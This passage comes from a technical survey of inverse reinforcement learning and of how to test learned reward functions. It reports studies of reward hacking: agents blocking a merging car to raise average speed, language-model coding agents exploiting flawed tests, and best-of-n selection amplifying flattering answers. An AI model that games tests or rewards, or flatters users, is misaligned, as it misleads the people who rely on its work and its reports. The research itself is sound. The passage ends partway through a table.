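Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that when there are few demonstrations, a discount factor lower than the demonstrator's often gives better results, even if the algorithm knows the demonstrator's.

They attribute this to overfitting. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 60% of its value, so an algorithm can explain a single demonstrated move by a reward almost anywhere on the map. A wrong guess then misdirects the agent in many places without demonstrations. At 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps only about 0.5% of its value, so the reward that explains the move has to be nearby.

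Let γ₀ be the demonstrator's discount factor, γ̂ the one that the algorithm uses for both learning and planning, N the number of demonstrated steps, |S| the number of states, and Rmax the largest possible reward. Let K be the number of different policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret from any starting state is at most

(2 Rmax / (1 − γ̂)²) × √( log(|S| K / 2δ) / 2N ) + Rmax (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

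The first term covers errors in the reward due to limited data. It shrinks as N grows but rises with γ̂, because these errors add up over more steps and because K gets larger. The second term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the demonstrator, and it falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. Together, they suggest that the best γ̂ is between 0 and γ₀.

For γ₀ = 0.99, the numbers are as follows, in multiples of Rmax:

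| Discount factor used for learning | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 × the square root | 90 |
| 0.99 | 20,000 × the square root | 0 |

No policy can lose more than Rmax / (1 − 0.99), or 100 Rmax, so the bound is informative only below that value. For a grid with 100 states, δ = 0.05 and K at its minimum of 1, the bound drops below 100 Rmax only after about 1,400 demonstrated steps with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 138,000 with 0.99. Even unlimited data would leave the bound at 90 Rmax for a discount factor of 0.9. The bound describes a trade-off but can't be used to choose a horizon.

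The proof has weaknesses too. An appendix derives the first term with √(N/2) instead of √(1/2N), which would make the bound grow with more data, and the explanation there doesn't resolve the conflict. The count of policies also relies on a strong assumption. Xu and colleagues set K to 1 for a discount factor of 0, which is right only if the best immediate action in each state is already fixed. An algorithm that can reward any action in any state can make any policy optimal at that discount factor by rewarding the actions the policy takes.

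### Four grid tasks

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid, with nine actions in each cell and a 10% chance of moving at random. Two kinds had a reward of 1 at each goal, with four goals in a 10-by-10 grid and six in a 15-by-15 grid. The other two were 10-by-10 grids with ten coloured objects scattered over them. In one, a cell containing an object gave a reward of 3 or 1, depending on the object's outer colour. In the other, a cell's reward depended in a more complicated way on how close it was to objects of each colour.

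The researchers tested two IRL algorithms, an early one based on linear programming and a maximum-entropy one. In both, the learned reward depended only on the state, so neither could simply reward the demonstrated actions. They tried discount factors below the true value of 0.99 with the first algorithm, and planning horizons shorter than the true 20 steps with the second. They then counted the cells in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's.

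The best horizon was shorter than the true one for both algorithms, all four tasks and every amount of data. When data were limited, errors generally fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply. The best horizon was long with the fewest demonstrations, became shorter with a moderate number, and lengthened again as more were added. The researchers suggest that when the algorithm knows very few of the demonstrator's moves, it gains most from extending them to neighbouring cells, which takes a long horizon. The bound alone implies that the shortest horizon would be best when data are scarcest.

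To choose a horizon without knowing the right answer, they used cross-validation. They held back a fifth of the demonstrated steps. They then drew 20 discount factors at random between 0 and the true one, and for each one learned a reward from the remaining steps. They kept the discount factor whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the held-out steps. This worked almost as well as choosing with access to the demonstrator's action in every cell, and clearly better than using the true discount factor.

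The conditions were favourable because the simulated demonstrators never made mistakes. For the maximum-entropy algorithm, the researchers also generated new demonstrations to match each horizon they tried, which isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

### Why a wrong horizon can still give the right behaviour

These results do not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that any error in the discount factor removes the worst-case guarantee on the learned reward. That theorem is about whether the reward ranks all policies correctly, while Xu and colleagues evaluate only the one policy produced by a reward and horizon that the algorithm learned together.

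In the earlier choice between A and B, the demonstrator chose A with a discount factor of 0.95. An algorithm that wrongly assumed 0.90 could learn a reward that leads an agent to choose A at 0.90 but B at 0.95. The reward would then be wrong, even though it reproduces the demonstrator's choice when combined with the assumed discount factor.

Developers who shorten the horizon for learning should therefore keep it short when the agent plans. Raising it afterwards to the "correct" value could undo the benefit or do damage.

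### What a change across horizons means

Developers can also learn a reward at several horizons and compare the results. It's safer to compare the plans than the learned rewards, which can differ even when the plans are the same. If the only unknown in the last example is the reward that A gives per step, the algorithm learns 1 at a discount factor of 0.95, 2 at 0.90 and 10 at 0.5, but the agent enters A every time.

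If the plans change sharply, the demonstrations don't determine what to do without an assumption about the horizon. The situations in which the plans differ are worth asking the user about. But a sharp change doesn't prove that any of the rewards is wrong, because even the true reward can produce one. For example, someone may reasonably accept a loan at one discount factor and refuse it at another. The change also doesn't reveal the demonstrator's horizon.

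A plan that stays the same when the assumed horizon changes is only weak evidence that the learned reward is correct. Suppose again that the user crosses the laptop nine times in ten because the detour is awkward to demonstrate. If the algorithm wrongly infers a reward for the first move from this, it will choose the laptop route at every horizon.

### Rewards that depend on the old environment

A learned reward can also work well in the environment where the algorithm learned it but fail when the dynamics change. Potential shaping doesn't always cause this failure. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the reward depends on the states both before and after a step.

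A learned reward can fail in a changed environment if the algorithm attaches the shaping to actions rather than states. In the cup task, suppose the action "left" takes the arm over the laptop and "right" takes it onto the detour. One reward that fits the user's behaviour is the advantage, which gives −3 for choosing "left" at the start and 0 for everything else. If someone then remounts the arm so that the two directions are reversed, the reward still penalises "left", so the arm goes right, over the laptop. If the algorithm had attached the −3 to arriving above the laptop, the arm would still have taken the detour.

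S′-redistribution causes a separate problem, as in the example of the perverse reward for spilling coffee. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new environment's dynamics differ from the original's in even one state, some rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior are as far apart as the STARC distance allows, whatever that behavior is.

One remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state. A shaping term usually depends on two states, so this restriction makes it harder for the learned reward to include one. But such a reward can't penalize certain actions, such as jerky movements.

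Adversarial IRL, a method by Fu, Luo and Levine, trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's and takes the reward from the classifier. In the PointMaze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, a policy trained on the reward from a version that uses only states did badly in the maze with the wall moved.

The same reward had already failed in the original maze, so that result doesn't show a failure to transfer. Unless a reward worked in the old environment, a poor result in a new one doesn't suggest that the reward depends on the old dynamics. Even if it did work there, the new result may be poor because the new environment contains states that the algorithm had no data about.

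### What a second environment can identify

Demonstrations in a new environment also provide new evidence about the reward. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues showed that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Two environments can be enough. These results assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator whose policy the algorithm knows exactly.

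The algebra shows why a second environment helps. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, every reward that fits a maximum-entropy policy π has the form

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

where V can be any function of the state. A single environment therefore leaves one unknown number per state. A second environment gives another equation of this kind, with its own policy, dynamics, discount factor and V. Since the reward is the same in both, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. That makes |S| × |A| equations for 2|S| unknowns, where |A| is the number of actions. Adding a constant to every reward always remains possible. If the equations rule out everything else, they determine the reward up to that constant.

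The second environment can have the same dynamics and a different discount factor. In the cup task, let x be the first-step reward of the laptop route minus that of the detour, and let y be the same difference for the second step. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 takes the detour 95% of the time, which reveals only that

x + 0.9 y = −3

The original reward (x = −3, y = 0) and the shaped reward from the first section (x = 6, y = −10) both fit. If the same user also takes the detour 95% of the time when planning with γ = 0.5, then x + 0.5y = −3 as well. Only x = −3, y = 0 satisfies both equations, which rules out the shaped reward.

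Researchers can't set a person's discount factor directly, but they could get a similar effect by giving the task a probability q of stopping after each step, which multiplies the discount factor by 1 − q. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 would require a 44% chance of stopping, and the person would have to understand that chance and plan for it.

Changing the dynamics can separate rewards that differ by S′-redistribution. Suppose a spill has reward u, a dry crossing has reward w, and the algorithm knows β and the other rewards. When the spill probability is 0.1, the user's choices imply that 0.1u + 0.9w = −4. A fuller cup raises the probability to 0.2, and the user's choices then imply that 0.2u + 0.8w = −8. Solving the two equations gives the sensible reward, u = −40 and w = 0.

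The spill probabilities in the two environments must differ enough to give a reliable estimate of the gap u − w. This gap equals the change in average reward divided by the change in spill probability. If a small sample makes the change in average reward wrong by 0.1, the estimated gap is wrong by 1 when the spill probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but by 10 when it rises only to 0.11.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour made this idea precise, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards* explains. In each environment, the changes to the reward that the demonstrator's behaviour would not reveal form a subspace. The angles between two environments' subspaces measure how different the environments are. If the largest angle is small, a reward learned in one environment works reliably in the other. If the second-smallest angle is large enough, demonstrations in both lead to a reward that works in any environment.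 The smallest angle doesn't matter, because behaviour in neither environment reveals a constant added to every reward.

Successful transfer to a very similar environment is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct, because errors hidden in the original environment are likely to stay hidden in the new one.

### Choosing the environment for the next demonstration

A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards*, the algorithm therefore chooses the environment for each new demonstration. It is given the dynamics of every available environment and models the reward as a weighted sum of known features.

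For each environment P, the algorithm calculates how strongly the demonstrator's policy would respond to a small change v in the weights. The stronger the response, the more information a demonstration gives about v. The value of the next demonstration in P is

gain(P) = max over v of [ information from P about v ] / [ information so far about v ]

During a warm-up phase, the algorithm uses each environment in turn, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward to calculate these quantities. After that, it always chooses the environment with the largest gain.

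The guarantee covers the worst shortfall in any of the available environments, where the shortfall is the value lost by planning with the learned reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, after n rounds of m demonstrations each, it is at most proportional to

d⋆ d / (n m)

Here d is the number of independent directions in which the environments together can reveal the reward, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects random variation in the demonstrations. The warm-up must last no more than half the rounds, and m must not be too large. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound, regardless of how many environments are available. If the algorithm kept cycling through the environments, the number of environments would replace d in the same analysis.

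For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for the directions that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce this term.

The guarantee starts far too late to be useful in practice. With the paper's experimental settings, the condition for ending the warm-up requires more than ten million demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that this condition is conservative, and their experiments used 100 demonstrations, about a third of them for the warm-up.

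In the first experiment, each run had ten training environments with 20 states and five actions. The researchers tested the results in 1,000 new environments. These are the worst shortfalls, multiplied by 100, for training environments that all differed from one another to a similar degree and for a set in which some were much more unusual than others:

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
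|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when the set was uneven, in which case it concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others and on the most unusual one. In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying actions, even though people often choose to learn a reward because it should carry over to new situations. When the researchers made all ten training environments equivalent, every method did about equally well on them, so that test could not have exposed a bad reward.

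The second experiment used 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The theory probably doesn't explain this advantage, because it predicts one only when there are more environments than directions to learn, and the reward here had 245 separate values.

The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, a maximum-entropy demonstrator moves at random, which reveals that all reachable places are equally good. A person might respond differently to an impossible task, for example by giving up, and the algorithm could wrongly infer a preference from this.

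### When the demonstrator doesn't fit the model

The demonstrators in these experiments followed the assumed model exactly. The theory also covers the slightly irrational demonstrators described earlier, whose behaviour fits a reward near the true one. Their shortfall under the true reward adds a constant term to the bound. If only β is wrong, this term is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β.

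But the guarantee applies only if the two rewards are extremely close. With the experiments' settings, the Euclidean distance between their weights can be at most about 0.000005, while the true weights can have a length of up to 1. If the true weights have length 1, a 1% error in β is too large for the guarantee to apply.

Using several environments can also reveal that the behavioural model is wrong, because they can supply more equations than there are unknowns. In the coffee example, the first two cups gave rewards of −40 for a spill and 0 for a dry crossing. A third cup with a spill probability of 0.3 should therefore have an average reward of −12. If the user behaves as though it were −30, no pair of rewards fits all three cups, so at least one assumption is wrong. Perhaps the user overestimates how easily a very full cup spills.

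This check doesn't detect a bias that stays the same in every environment. If the awkward detour makes crossing the laptop seem better by 5.2 with every cup, the algorithm learns −34.8 for a spill and 5.2 for a dry crossing, which fit all three cups perfectly.

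## What does training a new or stronger agent reveal?

Searching a learned dynamics model can expose an error in a learned reward before a robot acts on that reward. Training an agent on the reward is a more direct test, but the result depends on the optimiser. Every practical optimiser only approximates perfect planning, so it may never find the behaviour with the highest learned reward.

Suppose again that the learned reward wrongly gives 10 for every step that the arm holds the cup over the sink, and that one training attempt in a thousand takes the cup there. An agent that trains for 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of discovering this, so it will probably learn to deliver the coffee. An agent that trains for 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance. Both agents have the same faulty reward, so the weaker agent's good behaviour is poor evidence that the reward is right.

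### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Formally, R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. If R₁ is the learned reward and R₂ the true one, switching from π to π′ looks like progress but makes things worse. The definition of exploitable dynamics has the same form.

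One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A learned reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, although the true returns are 1 and 2. A learned reward that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, because the kitchen's missing reward of 1 can never outweigh a difference in reward from the other two rooms.

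That stops being true if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic has a learned return of 1 and a true return of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten has a lower learned return, 0.9, but a higher true return, 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, as with exploitable dynamics, this happens for any set of policies that includes a policy and its small variations, unless the two reward functions rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small shift in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

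Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, always has some unhackable reward that isn't equivalent to the true one, but a change in the true reward can make it hackable. If the kitchen is really worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, a learned reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same learned reward is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, when the kitchen is really worth more.

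Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable, so the label is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts even cases where a policy with a low learned reward happens to be excellent. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. Only experiments can show whether agents move to worse policies in practice.

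### Training a fresh agent on an old reward

Many algorithms learn a reward while an agent trains on it and collect new comparisons from the agent's latest behaviour. Researchers usually report how well that agent does. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues instead froze the finished reward and used it to train new agents from scratch. The new agents often did much worse than the original one.

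One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward and loses some for effort. A program answered 2,000 comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula and the true reward. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between batches of comparisons, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. When the original agent trained longer, it earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less.

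The comparisons used to train the reward model may explain this. An original agent that trained for 8 million steps soon ran well, so nearly all its clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues think that the reward model from the longer run overfitted to good running and learned little about how to get there. That would do little harm to an agent that already runs well, but a new agent starts by flailing and needs a reward that distinguishes better flailing from worse.

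A second test isolated a different cause. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agents rarely went outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and the neural network sometimes gave outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

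Averaging five networks solved the problem in this grid. All the new agents then did at least as well as the original ones, whose performance hardly changed. Roughly, if a network's errors on 200 outside cells are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the largest error will be about 13.7 on average, which is more than the true maximum reward of 10. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces this to about 6.1. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the networks share.

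Training the original agent for longer didn't always make new agents perform worse. In a simpler 10 by 10 grid, the learned reward began to get worse after 400,000 steps, as measured by its EPIC distance from the true reward, but new agents still did slightly better than the original ones.

A relearning failure matters if someone wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent. If they need only a working policy, they can keep the original agent and discard the reward. As with any test that scores a policy, the optimiser may also cause the failure. This is less likely in HalfCheetah, where the new agents used the same algorithm that had worked for the original agent.

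### Sudden drops as agents improve

The classic study of stronger agents, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), used nine faulty, hand-written rewards across four simulated settings: traffic control, COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. It mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

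In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those, the drop was sudden and came with a different kind of behaviour, a change the researchers call a phase transition.

One of these cases involved cars joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the faulty reward measured average speed. Agents with small neural networks let the car on the slip road merge, while those with large ones stopped it. Suppose all 20 cars travel at 17 metres per second if that car merges, but the other 19 travel at 20 if it stops. Stopping it raises the average speed from 17 to 19, but the stopped car never completes its journey.

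In the insulin task, the faulty reward measured only the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured the cost of treatment. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that their treatment cost more overall. At the study's prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, preventing one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 units.

The faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most of these tasks, even for the trained agents, so a positive correlation did not rule out reward hacking. Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks shot less but survived longer, and so earned a higher game score, the true reward.

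Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. This is a practical use for a weak optimiser, but none of their three detectors was reliable. Each scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

### Capability thresholds in language models

Recent evidence from language models is more mixed, and suggests that a model may be able to hack a reward without doing so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied models in a coding environment with flawed tests. Models visibly exploited the tests only once they were large enough to show a measurable ability to reason about what the tests would accept and how to exploit them. This pattern appeared in more than one model family. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this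 ability, while safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents in small grid worlds kept exploiting faulty rewards even when researchers used models of up to 14 billion parameters, changed the prompts, or gave the agents a longer history.

*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend to Pan and colleagues. It gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the finished programs. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank as models got stronger, though it never reached zero.

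These results may differ because honest work can earn the highest score in some tasks but not in others. A correct program passes every visible test, so a model that can write one gains nothing by cheating. In the motorway task, stopping the car scores higher than any honest solution, so a better optimiser is more likely to do it. A stronger agent therefore reveals a reward error most clearly when the error makes some bad behaviour score higher than all good behaviour.

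### Best-of-n as a cheap substitute

Training a large language model against every candidate reward takes a lot of compute. Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward with less compute. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and researchers keep the one that the learned reward scores highest. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, this leaves the model unchanged, but researchers can still measure how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual ones.

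They measure this by the KL divergence, which has a simple formula here. Let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

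The formula can overstate the change. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows examples where the exact divergence levels off below that bound. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

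Best-of-n exposes errors because it favours whatever is common among the highest-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that if undesirable answers are overrepresented among those answers, selection makes them more frequent, much as training does. Suppose 2% of a model's answers flatter the user and the learned reward scores all of these above every other answer. The probability of selecting a flattering answer is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 28% at n = 16 and 87% at n = 100. A tester could find this problem in an afternoon without training a model.

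### How well it predicts over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and had it label comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models. The true reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

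Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the learned reward, and over-optimisation was less severe with larger reward models. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

According to this formula, the true reward peaks at d = α / 2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At n = 16 the true reward is 0.99 and still rising, compared with 1.25 at the peak. A best-of-n test with a small n can therefore show the true reward rising even when stronger optimisation would lower it.

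The divergence at which best-of-n goes wrong isn't a safe limit for reinforcement learning, which diverged far more for the same improvement. Some of that change was unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the learned one, but reinforcement learning still started with a larger gap between the two rewards and eventually reached a higher true reward.

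Their results also differ from those of Pan and colleagues. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. But they tried only these two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

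σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data provide no information about any other answers. The best of N normally distributed values is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the second limit. Allowing a divergence much above log(pM) therefore increases the risk but not the possible gain.

They tested this with a true reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons for training and up to 8,192 answers per prompt for selection. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger models with clean labels, √(log M) was significantly better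 than log M, √M and M.

On this account, extra data helps only a little. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data raises the theoretical limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the answers to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. But the reweighted answers were still written by the original model, and they leave actual policy training to future work. If training gradually leads a model to a kind of answer it would almost never have written before, neither test would show how the reward scores it.

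Comparisons with real training suggest that this gap matters. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They were built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy generally predicted regret better for best-of-n than for PPO, and attributed this to best-of-n staying closer to the original model. So although a bad best-of-n result is good evidence of an error, a good result is mostly evidence about answers the original model already gives.

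### Errors that do no harm

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how particular errors affect training.

They study policy-gradient training, the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, where the answers share no features, each answer y has a score (its logit) that determines its probability. The score changes at the rate

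π(y) × ( r(y) − V )

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward of the model's answers. Answers with above-average rewards gain, but common answers gain much faster than rare ones.

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many bad answers with a reward of −1 share the rest. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The best answer becomes less likely at first. Once the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8 and learning almost stops.

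Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer's score drops slightly, and the best answer's rises at a rate of 0.020. The model goes straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They classify errors by their usual effects:

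| Error in the learned reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the model may learn to give it |
| A common bad answer scores above average but below the best | Harmful: training may stall there |
| An answer other than the best gets a wrong score below the initial average | Benign: the answer doesn't attract probability |
| An answer the model almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign: it has little influence |
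| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial: training avoids stalling there |

The claim about rare answers depends on how long the model trains, because the theorem requires the initial probability of the wrongly scored answers to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. If the features and the reward error have size 1 and the final policy may change by at most 5%, the limit is about 5 in a million after one unit of training time and 2 in ten billion after two. An error like the sink can therefore be benign in a short training run but become disastrous if training continues.

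The classification also depends on the starting model, since an answer that is rare for one model may be common for another. This fits the relearning failures, where a reward that worked for an experienced agent trained a new one poorly. The proofs cover only a simple kind of policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, so the researchers also ran experiments with language models.

### A revised measure of accuracy

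The usual way to evaluate a reward model is to count how often it scores a preferred answer above a rejected one. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected answer still scores below the average of the policy's own answers. A comparison counts as correct if

r(rejected) < max{ r(preferred), V }

Suppose a reward model gives a reward of 2 to the preferred answer and 3 to the rejected one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as an error if the policy's average reward is 2.5, but not if it is 5, because training would discourage both answers in the second case. This measure can miss harmful errors, since discouraging an excellent answer still does harm. A further version gives less weight to comparisons between answers that the policy is unlikely to write.

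To test these measures, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for training, and none of these measures yet predicts improvement well enough to replace a training run.

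The theory is also relevant to whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and another gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. But all-or-nothing rewards can fail, especially if the model almost never gets everything right at the start and so has almost no successes to learn from.

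## Can the reward be inspected directly, or reconstructed from a trained agent?

Researchers can also check a learned reward for errors by inspecting it without training an agent on it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies. They quote the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up.

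Inspecting a reward directly requires access to it, but developers often release a language model without the reward model used to train it. Some researchers therefore treat the trained model as a demonstrator and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to reconstruct a reward from its behaviour.

### Which parts of the image matter

Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the reward in simple games from images of an expert's play. The networks learned from the true reward, so human error played no part. The researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In a small grid game, they calculated how much the predicted reward changed when each pixel changed slightly. In Atari games, they blurred one region at a time. When a map suggested a rule, they tested it on handmade images.

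In the grid, the agent earns 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The agent hides the block by covering it, so the true reward depends on both the image before the step and the image after it. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after it. The researchers guessed that the learned reward was 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not. It was close to 1 when they removed the goal from the image, and close to 0 when they showed two goals and put the agent on one of them.

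The wrong rule still worked when both corners contained goals. The learned reward was then about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so agents trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The rule would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object and get no true reward.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward depended mostly on the ball. When the researchers removed the display, the Seaquest reward became much noisier and the Breakout reward didn't change. But the return of agents trained on these rewards fell less in Seaquest (24%) than in Breakout (37%). Agents trained on the true reward also did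 worse without the display, so the learned rewards may not explain either drop.

Saliency maps are a poor guide to behaviour because they treat all changes in the reward as equally important. In the cup task, potential shaping changed one step's reward by 10 without affecting the route, whereas adding 3.1 to the reward for crossing the laptop would send the arm over it. Michaud and colleagues also warn that these methods could create a false sense of security, since they can reveal faults but can't rule them out.

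### Removing the shaping first

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, deal with shaping by searching for the equivalent reward that is easiest to read. They choose the potential Φ that minimises

E[ f( R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ) ]

where f(x) is |x| or log(1 + |x|). This favours rewards that are zero for most steps. Another version favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The search only has to evaluate the reward, so it works however the reward was learned.

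Here is what the logarithmic version would give for two rewards from the cup task, the harmless shaped reward and one that wrongly gives a bonus of 4 for crossing the laptop.

| Step | Shaped reward | Simplified | Faulty reward | Simplified |
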